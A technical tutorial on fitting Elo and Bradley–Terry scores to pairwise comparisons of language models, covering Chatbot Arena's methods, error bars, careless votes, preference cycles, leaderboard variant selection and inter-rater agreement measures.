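### Fitting all the scores together

With two models, the inverse formula gives the lead directly. When there are more, it gives a separate lead for each pair, and model A's lead over B plus B's lead over C rarely equals A's lead over C exactly. The standard solution is maximum-likelihood fitting, which finds the scores that make the raters' choices most probable.

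For any proposed set of scores, the Elo formula gives a probability for each choice. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. With hundreds of comparisons that product is a tiny number, so the software adds up logarithms instead:

$$\ln L = \sum_{i<j} \left[\, w_{ij} \ln P(i \succ j) + w_{ji} \ln P(j \succ i) \,\right]$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times raters preferred model $i$ to model $j$, and the sum covers every pair. The best scores maximize $\ln L$.

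The software can start with equal scores and compute how many wins those scores predict for each model. It then raises the score of any model that won more often than predicted and lowers the score of any that won less often, repeating this until every model's predicted wins match its actual wins. The calculation is a logistic regression, as *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) points out, so any standard statistics package can do it.

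Because only differences matter, the developer has to fix one model's score, usually at zero, and measure the others from there.

Suppose raters make 200 comparisons for each pair among three models. They prefer A to B by 120 to 80, B to C by 110 to 90, and A to C by 130 to 70. Taken separately, these results give leads of about 70, 35 and 108 points. The first two add up to 105, so they don't quite agree with the third.

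A won 250 of its 400 comparisons, B won 190 and C won 160. With C fixed at zero, Elo scores of 106.8 for A and 35.6 for B reproduce those totals.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Lead from that pair alone | Lead in the joint fit | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60.0% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 60.1% |
| B against C | 55.0% | 34.9 | 35.6 | 55.1% |
| A against C | 65.0% | 107.5 | 106.8 | 64.9% |

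The fit spreads the disagreement of about 2 points almost evenly over the three pairs. Its log-likelihood is −401.7, compared with −415.9 if all three models had the same score, so the observed choices are about 1.4 million times as probable under the fitted scores as under equal scores.

The fit can also predict win rates for pairs that raters never compared. If they had never compared A with C, adding A's lead over B to B's lead over C would put A 105 points ahead of C. That predicts a win rate of 64.7%, close to the 65% in the example. This saves a lot of work when there are dozens of models, but it assumes that preferences carry over from one opponent to another.

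If raters preferred A every time, there would be no finite best score for A, because raising it would always improve the fit. Adding a small penalty for large scores prevents this. Arena, the company that now runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, includes an optional penalty of this kind in its published formula.

### When no set of scores fits well

The three results above were nearly consistent. Suppose instead that A and C had tied against each other, at 100 wins each, with the other results unchanged. B and C would then have 190 total wins each, so the fit would give them the same score and put A 35 points above both. Those scores would predict win rates of 55% for A against B, 50% for B against C, and 55% for A against C. The observed rates would be 60%, 55% and 50%, so every prediction would be wrong by 5 percentage points.

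Publishing only the Elo scores hides any mismatch between predicted and observed win rates. Both rates are easy to print side by side, as in the table above, and comparing them shows whether one number per model is a fair summary. Circular preferences are an extreme case of this mismatch.

When the results conflict, the scores also depend on how often raters compared each pair, because the fit gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons. If raters had compared A and C 2,000 times and still split evenly, A's lead over C would shrink from 35 points to 5. B would fall 15 points below C, even though all the win rates would be unchanged and B would still beat C 55% of the time.

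This matters for Chatbot Arena, which doesn't show every pair of models equally often. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site concentrated votes on pairs whose ranking was still uncertain, then compensated by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of showing that pair. If the site shows one pair ten times as often as another, each vote on the rarer pair counts ten times as much. The weighting is meant to produce the scores the site would get if it showed every pair equally often. Arena still promises this correction in its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), because new and leading models may appear more often than others.

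Reweighting makes the scores independent of the schedule, but doesn't make conflicting results consistent. In the example, it would bring back the fit in which every prediction was 5 points off.

### Updating after each comparison

Chess federations traditionally calculate Elo ratings differently. They update the two players' ratings after each game and don't go back to old results. In a comparison test, the rule for each model would be

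$$R_{\text{new}} = R + K(S - E)$$

$R$ is the model's current score and $E$ is the win probability that the Elo formula predicts for it. $S$ is 1 if the model won and 0 if it lost. $K$ scales the change in score, which is larger after a surprising win than after an expected one.

The joint fit also uses the difference $S - E$. The software sums it over all of each model's comparisons and adjusts the scores until every model's sum is zero. The running update instead uses each comparison once, with the scores the models have at that moment, so the order of the comparisons affects the result.

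For example, A and B both start at 1,000, $K$ is 32, and each model wins two of four comparisons. B's score is always 2,000 minus A's.

| Order of winners | A after 1st | A after 2nd | A after 3rd | A after 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, B | 1,016.0 | 1,030.5 | 1,011.7 | 994.7 |
| B, B, A, A | 984.0 | 969.5 | 988.3 | 1,005.3 |

In the first order, A is the favourite by the third comparison, so it loses more points from its losses than it gained from its wins, and it finishes about 11 points behind B. In the second order, it finishes 11 points ahead. The joint fit gives A and B equal scores in both orders.

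A smaller $K$ reduces the effect. With $K$ at 4, the final gap is only 0.2 points. But the scores then move away from their starting values much more slowly, so a new model needs many more comparisons to reach an accurate score.

Collecting more comparisons does not solve the problem, because the latest results always move the scores. For two equally good models, the update rule implies that the gap between their scores keeps fluctuating around zero, with a standard deviation of roughly 75 points when $K$ is 32 and still about 26 when $K$ is 4. Arena says that its own running scores never converge, while those from the joint fit do.

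Favouring recent games is partly an advantage in chess, because players improve and decline, so a recent game is better evidence of a player's current strength than an old one. A saved snapshot of a language model doesn't change, so there is no reason to favour the latest comparison.

### What order and K did in experiments

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured these effects for language models in *Elo Uncovered*. They simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models, then shuffled the results into up to 10,000 orders and recalculated the running scores for each.

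When the better model won at least 60% of the time, the scores were stable. When its win rate was near 50%, scores from a single ordering of the comparisons often put the worse model ahead or failed to separate the two clearly, and a higher $K$ made this more common. Averaging the scores over about 100 orderings removed most of the instability.

Boubdir and colleagues then simulated three models. In one scenario, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, but A and C never met. All three started at 1,400. The first row below gives the scores those win rates imply, and the other rows give the running scores from the simulation.

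| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the win rates | 1,530 | 1,339 | 1,332 |
| K = 1, one order | 1,502 | 1,337 | 1,360 |
| K = 1, average of 100 orders | 1,496 | 1,343 | 1,361 |
| K = 16, one order | 1,509 | 1,379 | 1,312 |
| K = 16, average of 100 orders | 1,526 | 1,341 | 1,333 |

With $K$ at 1, C finished above B, and averaging over orders did not help. The researchers attribute this to the slow updates, and the results support that explanation. B lost points directly to A, while C could lose points only through its comparisons with B, and its score was still falling when the data ran out. With $K$ at 16, the averaged scores came very close to the implied ones. A single order at the same $K$ ranked the models correctly but put B 67 points above C, when the correct gap was about 7.

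The team also used human judgements on 400 prompts, leaving out ties. Raters preferred one Flan model to a smaller one 64% of the time, and their Elo scores hardly depended on the order of the comparisons or on $K$. Raters split 51 to 49 between two Dolly models. Those models' scores were volatile when calculated from a single order, but stabilised when the team averaged them over 100 orders with a fairly small $K$.

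Boubdir and colleagues recommend averaging scores over at least 100 orderings of the comparisons, and using a smaller $K$ when the models are closely matched and a larger $K$ when one is clearly better. Averaging is sound advice for anyone who has to use running updates. The advice on $K$ is harder to follow, because the developer runs the test to find out how close the models are. The joint fit needs neither step, since it has no $K$ and ignores order.

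Their criticism doesn't apply to every paper that reports Elo scores. They list Anthropic's 2021 and 2022 papers among those using the system, but Bai and colleagues fitted scores to win rates between pairs of models, which don't depend on the order of the comparisons. Readers should therefore check how a paper calculated its scores, because "Elo" can refer to scores updated after each comparison or scores fitted to win rates.

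### Why Chatbot Arena switched

*Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) launched the site's first leaderboard in May 2023 with running Elo scores. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a demonstration in which replaying the same votes in reverse order shifted the models' scores substantially.

LMSYS, which then ran the site, first tried to find a $K$ that kept the scores steady but let new models rise quickly, then settled on averaging the scores over 1,000 shuffles of the votes. In December 2023 it switched to the joint fit, and its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains why. The site had every vote in one place, whereas a chess federation may need a rule that organisers around the world can apply separately. Most of the site's models also stayed the same over time.

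The joint fit and the average over shuffles gave very similar scores and almost the same ranking. The joint fit mainly improved the error bars, which had been too wide because they reflected the variability of individual running scores.

The assumption that models stay the same needs checking for models served over the internet, because a company can change one without changing its name. LMSYS had been combining votes for two versions of GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that predicts a 57% win rate for the older version. Some of that gap could have come from changes in the site's users, or from the older version never having been compared with the newest models. To check, LMSYS put the older version back online, and it was still performing strongly after 1,000 new votes.

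Running updates still make sense where the competitors' skill changes. Arena uses them in a game in which people try to make models produce forbidden phrases. It ranks the players along with the models, and people get better at such games with practice.

### Counting ties

The Bradley–Terry model has only two outcomes, so LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. In the log-likelihood, this means adding half the ties between $i$ and $j$ to $w_{ij}$ and half to $w_{ji}$. In the running update, $S$ is 0.5 for a tie.

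Software for logistic regression may accept only whole wins and losses, which rules out entering a tie as half a win. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena instead counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win plus one loss. The best-fitting scores are the same as with half-wins because the proportions are the same. The error bars must still be based on the number of comparisons raters made, not the doubled count.

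Counting each tie as half a win for both models hides how often raters tied. Two models that tie 200 times get equal scores, and so do two models that win 100 comparisons each, even though raters had no preference in the first case and had one every time in the second. Some extensions of the scoring model give ties their own probability. A simpler option is to publish the tie rate next to the scores.

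### Reading Arena's numbers

The fitted scores centre on zero or on a chosen baseline, and a public leaderboard full of small and negative numbers would be awkward to read. Arena therefore converts its coefficients to a chess-like range. As Huang and colleagues write it,

$$\text{displayed score} = 400\,\hat{\theta} + 1000 + \text{shift}$$

where $\hat{\theta}$ is the model's fitted coefficient. The shift gives a chosen reference model a fixed score. At the time this was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114. Neither the 1,000 nor the shift affects any prediction. In the three-model example, placing C at 1,000 would give A about 1,107 and B about 1,036.

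The factor of 400 gives ordinary Elo points only if the coefficients come from a formula that uses powers of 10. Huang and colleagues define theirs with powers of $e$, as does Arena in a post where it calls the conversion "purely cosmetic". The right factor for those coefficients is 174. In the three-model example, A's coefficient would be 0.615, and multiplying it by 400 would give A a lead of 246 points over C. An Elo lead of that size implies that A beats C 80% of the time, but it actually does so 65% of the time. Arena's older ranking code avoided this error by building the factor $\ln 10$ into the regression. A developer can check new code with two models and a 64% win rate, which should give a lead of 100 points.

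The joint fit is also easy to extend, as the corrections for length and formatting showed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Users in these chats favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression, which estimates them together with the models' scores.

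Models at the top of such a leaderboard are often closer than their four-digit scores make them look. *Arena-Rank*, the open-source software behind LMArena's rankings, includes an example based on votes released in July 2025. In that example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is first with 1,124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth with 1,061. By the Elo formula, a 63-point gap means users would prefer Pro to Flash about 59% of the time.

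## Judging how far an Elo ranking can be trusted

A fitted Elo score is an estimate from a limited number of choices, and a second batch of comparisons would give a slightly different one. Suppose A wins a share $p$ of $n$ independent comparisons with B. Chance typically moves that share by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, its standard error. To convert this to Elo points, multiply it by the slope of the formula that turns win rates into leads, which is $400/(\ln 10 \cdot p(1-p))$. The result is

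$$\text{SE}(D) = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \quad \text{when } p \approx 0.5$$

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate contains the true gap in about 95% of tests.

| Comparisons between two close models | Standard error of win rate | Standard error of Elo gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 34.7 | ±68 |
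| 500 | 2.2 points | 15.5 | ±30 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 7.8 | ±15 |

With 500 comparisons, a measured lead of 20 points is compatible with anything from a 10-point deficit to a 50-point lead.

A true lead of 20 points means that raters prefer the better model about 53% of the time. The margin shrinks to 20 points at about 1,160 comparisons, but a developer who stops there will miss the difference half the time, because chance is as likely to make the measured lead too small as too large. To detect it in 80% of tests, the true lead has to equal 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84), which gives

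$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 347}{20}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}400$$

Halving the gap quadruples the number. A 10-point gap takes about 9,400 comparisons, and a 100-point gap only about 100.

These figures count only comparisons with a winner. The median tie rate for close pairs on Chatbot Arena is 21%, and at that rate, detecting a 20-point gap takes about 3,000 comparisons, including ties. Counting ties as half-wins does not reduce this number, because it shrinks the gap and its standard error in the same proportion.

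### Evidence from a third model

Comparisons with other models also improve the estimate of A's lead over B. If raters make $n$ comparisons for each pair among A, B and C, adding A's lead over C to C's lead over B gives a second, indirect estimate. This estimate includes the errors in both leads, so its variance (the squared standard error) is twice that of the direct estimate, and it gets half the weight in the joint fit. The combined estimate is as precise as one from $1.5n$ direct comparisons.

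With $M$ models of roughly equal strength and $n$ comparisons for every pair, fitting all the results together estimates each Elo gap as precisely as $Mn/2$ direct comparisons between the two models would. Ten models with 100 comparisons per pair give each gap a standard error of 15.5 points, the same as 500 direct comparisons. This greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed per pair when a test covers many snapshots, as the one in *Constitutional AI* did.

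The three-model example in the previous section had 200 comparisons per pair, so each gap has a standard error of about 20 points. A's 71-point lead over B is clear, but B's 36-point lead over C is uncertain because its confidence interval runs from −4 to 75, which includes zero.

Comparing models A and B indirectly, through their results against C, can mislead. If raters dislike something about C that only shows up next to A, the indirect estimate is biased, and more votes will not fix it. If no chain of comparisons connects two sets of models, the votes cannot be used to estimate the gap between the sets.

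Two models' scores can differ detectably even when their published intervals overlap, because each interval usually describes one model's score, not the gap between two. Readers often treat overlap as a tie and so miss some of these differences. Suppose two scores have independent errors and a standard error of 8 points each. Their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 31 points, but the gap has a standard error of 11, so it is distinguishable from zero at 22. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's position, giving the best and worst ranks that the models' intervals allow. The spread is also based on comparing the ends of separate intervals, so it can show models as tied when their scores differ detectably.

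### Votes that are not independent

The workers who tested Anthropic's assistant in 2022 typically made about four comparisons per conversation. If a conversation was about tax law and model A is better at it than model B, A probably won all four comparisons, and the last three added little information. Arena lets people vote as often as they like, even within the same chat, although it draws new models after each vote.

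Votes from one person also share that person's tastes. Suppose 20 workers make 100 comparisons each between two models that are equal on average, but the workers' personal win rates for A vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of the overall win rate is then

$$\frac{0.10^2}{20} + \frac{0.24}{2000} = 0.00062$$

This gives the Elo gap a standard error of 17 points, compared with 8 from the simple formula. The 2,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 400 independent ones. More comparisons from the same 20 workers could not bring the error below about 15 points, because the first term depends only on the number of workers. The 17-point error is the right one for a developer who wants to know what people outside this group would prefer.

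A developer can measure this by resampling whole workers:

1. Draw 20 workers at random from the 20, with replacement. A worker drawn twice contributes all her comparisons twice, and a worker not drawn contributes none.
2. Refit all the Elo scores and record the gap of interest.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded gaps is the interval.

Resampling conversations works the same way and is better when thousands of people contribute one conversation each. When the same people return for many conversations, resampling workers covers both kinds of dependence. If the prompts come from a short fixed list, such as the 20 per language in the Indian-language study, the developer should resample prompts too. Intervals from only 20 workers still tend to be too narrow, so it helps to check whether the ranking holds when each prolific worker is left out in turn.

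Ordinary resampling of individual votes doesn't account for any of this. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) raise the problem for Arena's intervals in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, since the same people may judge several prompts. Outsiders often can't correct for it. For example, the public Arena votes that Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* do not identify the voter.

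### Careless votes shrink the scale

Some raters click without reading. If a share $c$ of votes are coin flips and attentive raters prefer A with probability $p$, the observed win rate is

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-c)\,p + \frac{c}{2}$$

If raters decide 30% of comparisons by coin flip, a true win rate of 70% appears as $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.15 = 64\%$, and an Elo lead of 147 points shrinks to 100. A rater who always picks the response on the left has the same effect as one who flips a coin, provided the interface randomises the order.

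| True lead | True win rate | Observed win rate with 30% coin flips | Observed lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52.9% | 52.0% | 14 |
| 147 | 70.0% | 64.0% | 100 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 78.6% | 226 |

Even a model that attentive raters always preferred would win only 85% of the time, a lead of 301 points. Collecting more votes narrows the error bars but leaves the leads too small. Detecting these smaller gaps also takes more comparisons. The number required grows by a factor of $1/(1-c)^2$, so the 2,400 comparisons needed for a 20-point gap become about 4,800.

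A developer can estimate $c$ by mixing in pairs where one response is obviously bad. Half of the coin flips will favor the good response, so if raters choose the bad one 15% of the time, about 30% of votes are coin flips. This is probably an underestimate for ordinary pairs, where raters guess more often.

Random votes spread evenly over all pairs do not change the expected order of two models, but they make chance more likely to reverse it. Huang and colleagues report an experiment by Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), who replaced 10% of votes with random ones and found that two models moved by up to five ranks.

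Conscientious raters can have the same effect when a difference is hard to see. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the responses are about equally good from those that are hard because checking the difference takes effort. Both produce win rates near 50%. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A is

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

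where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a rater would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention that the pair receives and $\eta$ covers habits such as favouring one position. If $\beta$ is the same for every pair and $\eta$ is zero, inattention only compresses the scale. If attention varies between pairs, it can change the ranking.

Xing gives an example in which A is best, B second and C worst. In one version, with 100 comparisons per pair, raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, A to C by 60 to 40, and B to C by 88 to 12. The majority prefers the better model in every pair, but A has 120 wins in total and B has 128, so the joint fit puts B about 20 points ahead of A. This could happen if B's advantages over C are obvious and A's are not. The example is constructed, and Xing does not show that any real leaderboard has made this mistake, but it is a good reason to check the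 direct result between the top two models before declaring a winner.

### What a single scale cannot represent

More votes bring the joint fit closer to the true scores only if such scores exist, a condition that Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) include in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. Every model wins half its comparisons, so the fit scores all three equally and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 10 percentage points each time.

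On a single scale, the leads around any loop of models must add up to zero, with deficits counted as negative. Xing proves the converse, that if every loop adds up to zero, one set of scores reproduces all the win rates. In the three-model example from the previous section, A's lead over B, B's lead over C and C's deficit against A add up to about −2 points. In the cycle, the total is 211. With 200 comparisons per pair, the total has a standard error of about 43 points, so −2 is consistent with chance and 211 is strong evidence of a cycle.

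Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. For example, one third of raters might rank three models in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of all raters would then prefer A to B, two thirds would prefer B to C, and two thirds would prefer C to A.

Two models can get equal Elo scores even when groups of raters strongly disagree about which is better. Suppose half the raters want short answers and prefer A 80% of the time, while the other half want detailed answers and prefer B 80% of the time. The overall win rate is 50%, so the models get equal scores, although A leads by 241 points in the first group and trails by 241 in the second. If the site then attracts more people who like short answers, so that they cast 60% of the votes, A's win rate rises to 56% and it takes a 42-point lead, even though neither the models nor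 anyone's opinion has changed.

These votes satisfy the loop condition, so checking that condition won't reveal the split. To find it, the developer has to compare win rates between groups or check whether individual raters consistently lean one way.

### How often cycles occur

Chance produces some cycles even when a single scale fits perfectly. Three equally good models have a one in four chance of showing a cycle, since two of the eight possible combinations of pairwise results are circular. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that when models are spread evenly along the scale, chance cycles come almost entirely from close neighbours. A cycle among models hundreds of points apart would therefore be much stronger evidence against a single scale than one among three adjacent models on a leaderboard.

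Xing estimates that 4.2% of the preference pattern in human votes from Chatbot Arena is cyclic, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise would produce. So some of the cyclic pattern is real, but a single scale captures nearly all of the preference pattern.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed evidence from AI judges. Two OpenAI models compared responses in both orders, and the study checked each prompt for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4% to 8% of prompts, depending on which three models it was judging, and most often when all three were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were circular on 21% to 23%. Random guessing would give 25%, so GPT-3.5-Turbo could barely tell the responses apart.

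When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all the prompts, they no longer found cycles among any three of the 20 models. The win rates still did not fit one scale exactly, and rankings based on win rates against a single baseline model changed with the choice of baseline. Comparing every pair and fitting Bradley–Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%.

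On this evidence, cycles are a minor problem for ranking whole models. They matter more for training a reward model, which has to score individual responses.

### When two votes change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change a ranking's top model. Testing every subset would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to confirm the change. In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing just two, or 0.003% of the data, changed the top model.

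| Comparisons | Removed to change the leader | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In both of the Chatbot Arena votes, a GPT-4 preview model lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna-13B and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Removing the two votes moved it above another GPT-4 preview. One user asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted C++ projects for a student's CV. When the researchers showed GPT-5.1 the answers, it picked the GPT-4 preview's answer both times.

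Surprising results like these move scores the most, but each one still has a tiny effect. If a model has 5,000 votes and wins about 72% of them, removing one loss that had a 5% probability under the fit raises its score by less than 0.2 points. Two such votes can reverse a lead of about a third of a point, but a lead that small is not meaningful anyway.

The team's random-removal test also points to a near-tie. When they removed a random 1% of Chatbot Arena votes, the leader changed in 23 of 100 trials. Removing that many votes at random typically moves a gap by only a tenth of its standard error, so the original lead must have been smaller than that. On every other dataset in the study, the leader stayed first in all 100 random trials.

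Worst-case removal therefore shows that a conclusion rests on very few votes. It does not measure how likely a new sample is to reverse the ranking, because ordinary sampling does not single out the votes that hurt one model most. It also does not show that the two votes were wrong, since the people who cast them may have had good reasons that an AI judge would miss.

The method is still useful alongside error bars because its result doesn't depend on the votes being independent, and it identifies particular votes that someone can read. It also reveals a risk of manipulation, since anyone who can add votes can move a close ranking. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Min and colleagues (2025), in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking.

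MT-bench's ranking was much more robust. The benchmark has 80 carefully written questions, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert judges and better questions explain the difference. Both may help, but MT-bench also includes only six models, so a much larger share of its votes bears directly on the top two. When the team removed the models ranked second to fifth from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader took 63 votes. That is still only 0.1% of the original total, but the count is close to MT-bench's 92. The wider gap between the remaining models accounts for much of the improvement.

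### Testing many variants and publishing one

A company can also gain from chance, without manipulating votes, by submitting several variants of a model to a leaderboard, comparing their scores in private and releasing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. It found none from academic laboratories. Researchers at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, led the study.

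To see how much luck alone can raise the top score, suppose all the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, their measured scores have a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 10 variants will on average be 1.5 standard errors, or 10 points, above its true score, and the highest-scoring of 50 will be 14 points above. With only 1,000 votes per variant, these figures rise to 17 and 25.

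The Cohere-led team demonstrated this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the copies' confidence intervals overlap, and the difference is only about one standard error. But this does not answer the objection, because a company that may choose which copy to publish can pick the one that scored higher by chance.

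The two sides disagree much more about the size of the gain. In the study's simulation, testing several variants raised the best score by about 100 points with 10 variants in its summary, but by about 50 points with 20 variants in its main text. LMArena reports a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 points from the simple calculation. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, says the larger figures come from an arbitrary assumption about how widely variants' scores differ. LMArena's estimate of the effect of luck is much more convincing.

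Variants can also differ in how much people really like them. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B did about equally well in internal tests but scored 1,097 and 1,059 on Arena. LMArena argues that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair if the company releases the model it tested, but the ranking is still unequal if it compares one company's best of 27 variants with another company's only attempt. The winner is also the variant that best suits Arena's voters, including their taste for length and formatting.

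LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit variants. It also promised to label some scores as provisional. Under its *Leaderboard Policy*, if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score was provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Under the broader policy of April 2026, Arena marks any model tested anonymously before its release as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. Companies may still test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw some of them, although *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended that Arena publish every score.

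Fresh votes remove the effect of luck, but more slowly if the site pools them with the old ones. If it pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it, three fifths of the advantage due to luck remains, so 11 points become about 7. Scoring the released model on fresh votes alone would remove the bias at once, but the interval would be wider.

Private testing also gives companies data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. In the paper's experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not show how far a model would climb on the live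 site. It does suggest that a company can improve its results on Arena-style prompts without making its model much better at anything else.

### Users who want different things

Moondra and colleagues argue that Arena's overall ranking is misleading because it averages over groups that disagree, especially speakers of different languages. They analysed about 89,000 votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages, and fitted separate rankings by language and task. Models' positions varied widely between these rankings. For example, Grok 4 was among the top five overall but ranked last for Afro-Asiatic languages.

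Language differences are plausible, since a model can write excellent English and poor Amharic, but several of the paper's statistics are weaker evidence than they look. The paper reports that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same pair of models offsets them. The same figure would arise if everyone had the same tastes and the better model in each pair won 64% of the time, as a 100-point Elo lead predicts. Out of every 100 votes, the 36 for the weaker model would cancel 36 of the 64 for the stronger one, making 72 cancelled votes in total.

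The paper also describes the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable because 50 points separate first from last, a gap it equates with a 53% win rate. Its own base-10 formula gives 57%, and the lower figure comes from using powers of $e$, the mix-up described in the previous section. With enough comparisons, even a small gap can be statistically significant. About 400 direct comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 50-point difference.

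The separate rankings predicted votes within their groups far better than the overall ranking did. However, the researchers tested each ranking on the same votes used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes. A ranking of 52 models has 51 adjustable gaps, so it can match 50 votes almost perfectly even if it would be useless for predicting new ones. Rankings fitted to random groups had smaller spreads than those fitted to languages, which supports the paper's claim if the random groups were as small as the language groups.

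The team also selected five rankings that together cover over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. A vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts its winner confidently enough. This standard is easy to meet after the fact, because a ranking with wide gaps and its reverse would together cover most votes. A fairer test would be to fit a ranking to half of each language's votes and check whether it predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

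## Measuring agreement between people

Elo scores summarise raters' choices, but they don't show whether other raters would have made the same choices. To find out, a developer can give two people the same pairs of responses and calculate their agreement rate, the share of pairs on which they pick the same response.

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would agree by guessing. With two options, they would agree half the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, people picked the best of four outputs, so guessers would have agreed 25% of the time. Pairs of labelers agreed 46% of the time when choosing summaries. After adjusting for guessing, that is about as good as agreeing on 63% of two-way choices.

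### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters have got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose each rater picks the left-hand response half the time. By chance, both would pick left on 25% of pairs and right on another 25%, so $p_e$ is 50%. An agreement rate of 63% then gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.26. If people used the four options equally often, the four-way rate of 46% gives a kappa of 0.28.

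Kappa behaves differently when one label is rare. Suppose two raters mark 100 responses as harmful or harmless, with these results:

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: harmful | 1 | 4 |
| Rater 1: harmless | 4 | 91 |

Suppose two raters label 100 responses as harmless or harmful and agree on 92 of them. Each rater calls 95 responses harmless, so chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa is only 0.16. The low kappa reflects how rarely the raters agree on which responses are harmful, since both flagged only one of the nine that either of them flagged.

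Real datasets can be even more lopsided. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was exactly zero. Two reviewers in *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) agreed 94.9% of the time on whether topic labels were correct, but kappa was 0.561 because they marked nearly all the labels correct.

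In a pairwise test, kappa also depends on how the developer records the choices. Suppose two raters each prefer a strong model to a weak one 90% of the time and agree on 84% of pairs. If the developer records which model won, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.11. If the developer records whether the left or right response won, and the order was random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.68. The first kappa measures whether the raters agree about which pairs the weak model won. The second measures whether they tend to pick the same response, which is usually what readers want to know.

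Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skip items, and can count large disagreements on a scale more heavily than small ones. With two labels and no missing data, alpha is usually close to kappa, and both are 0.16 in the harmfulness example.

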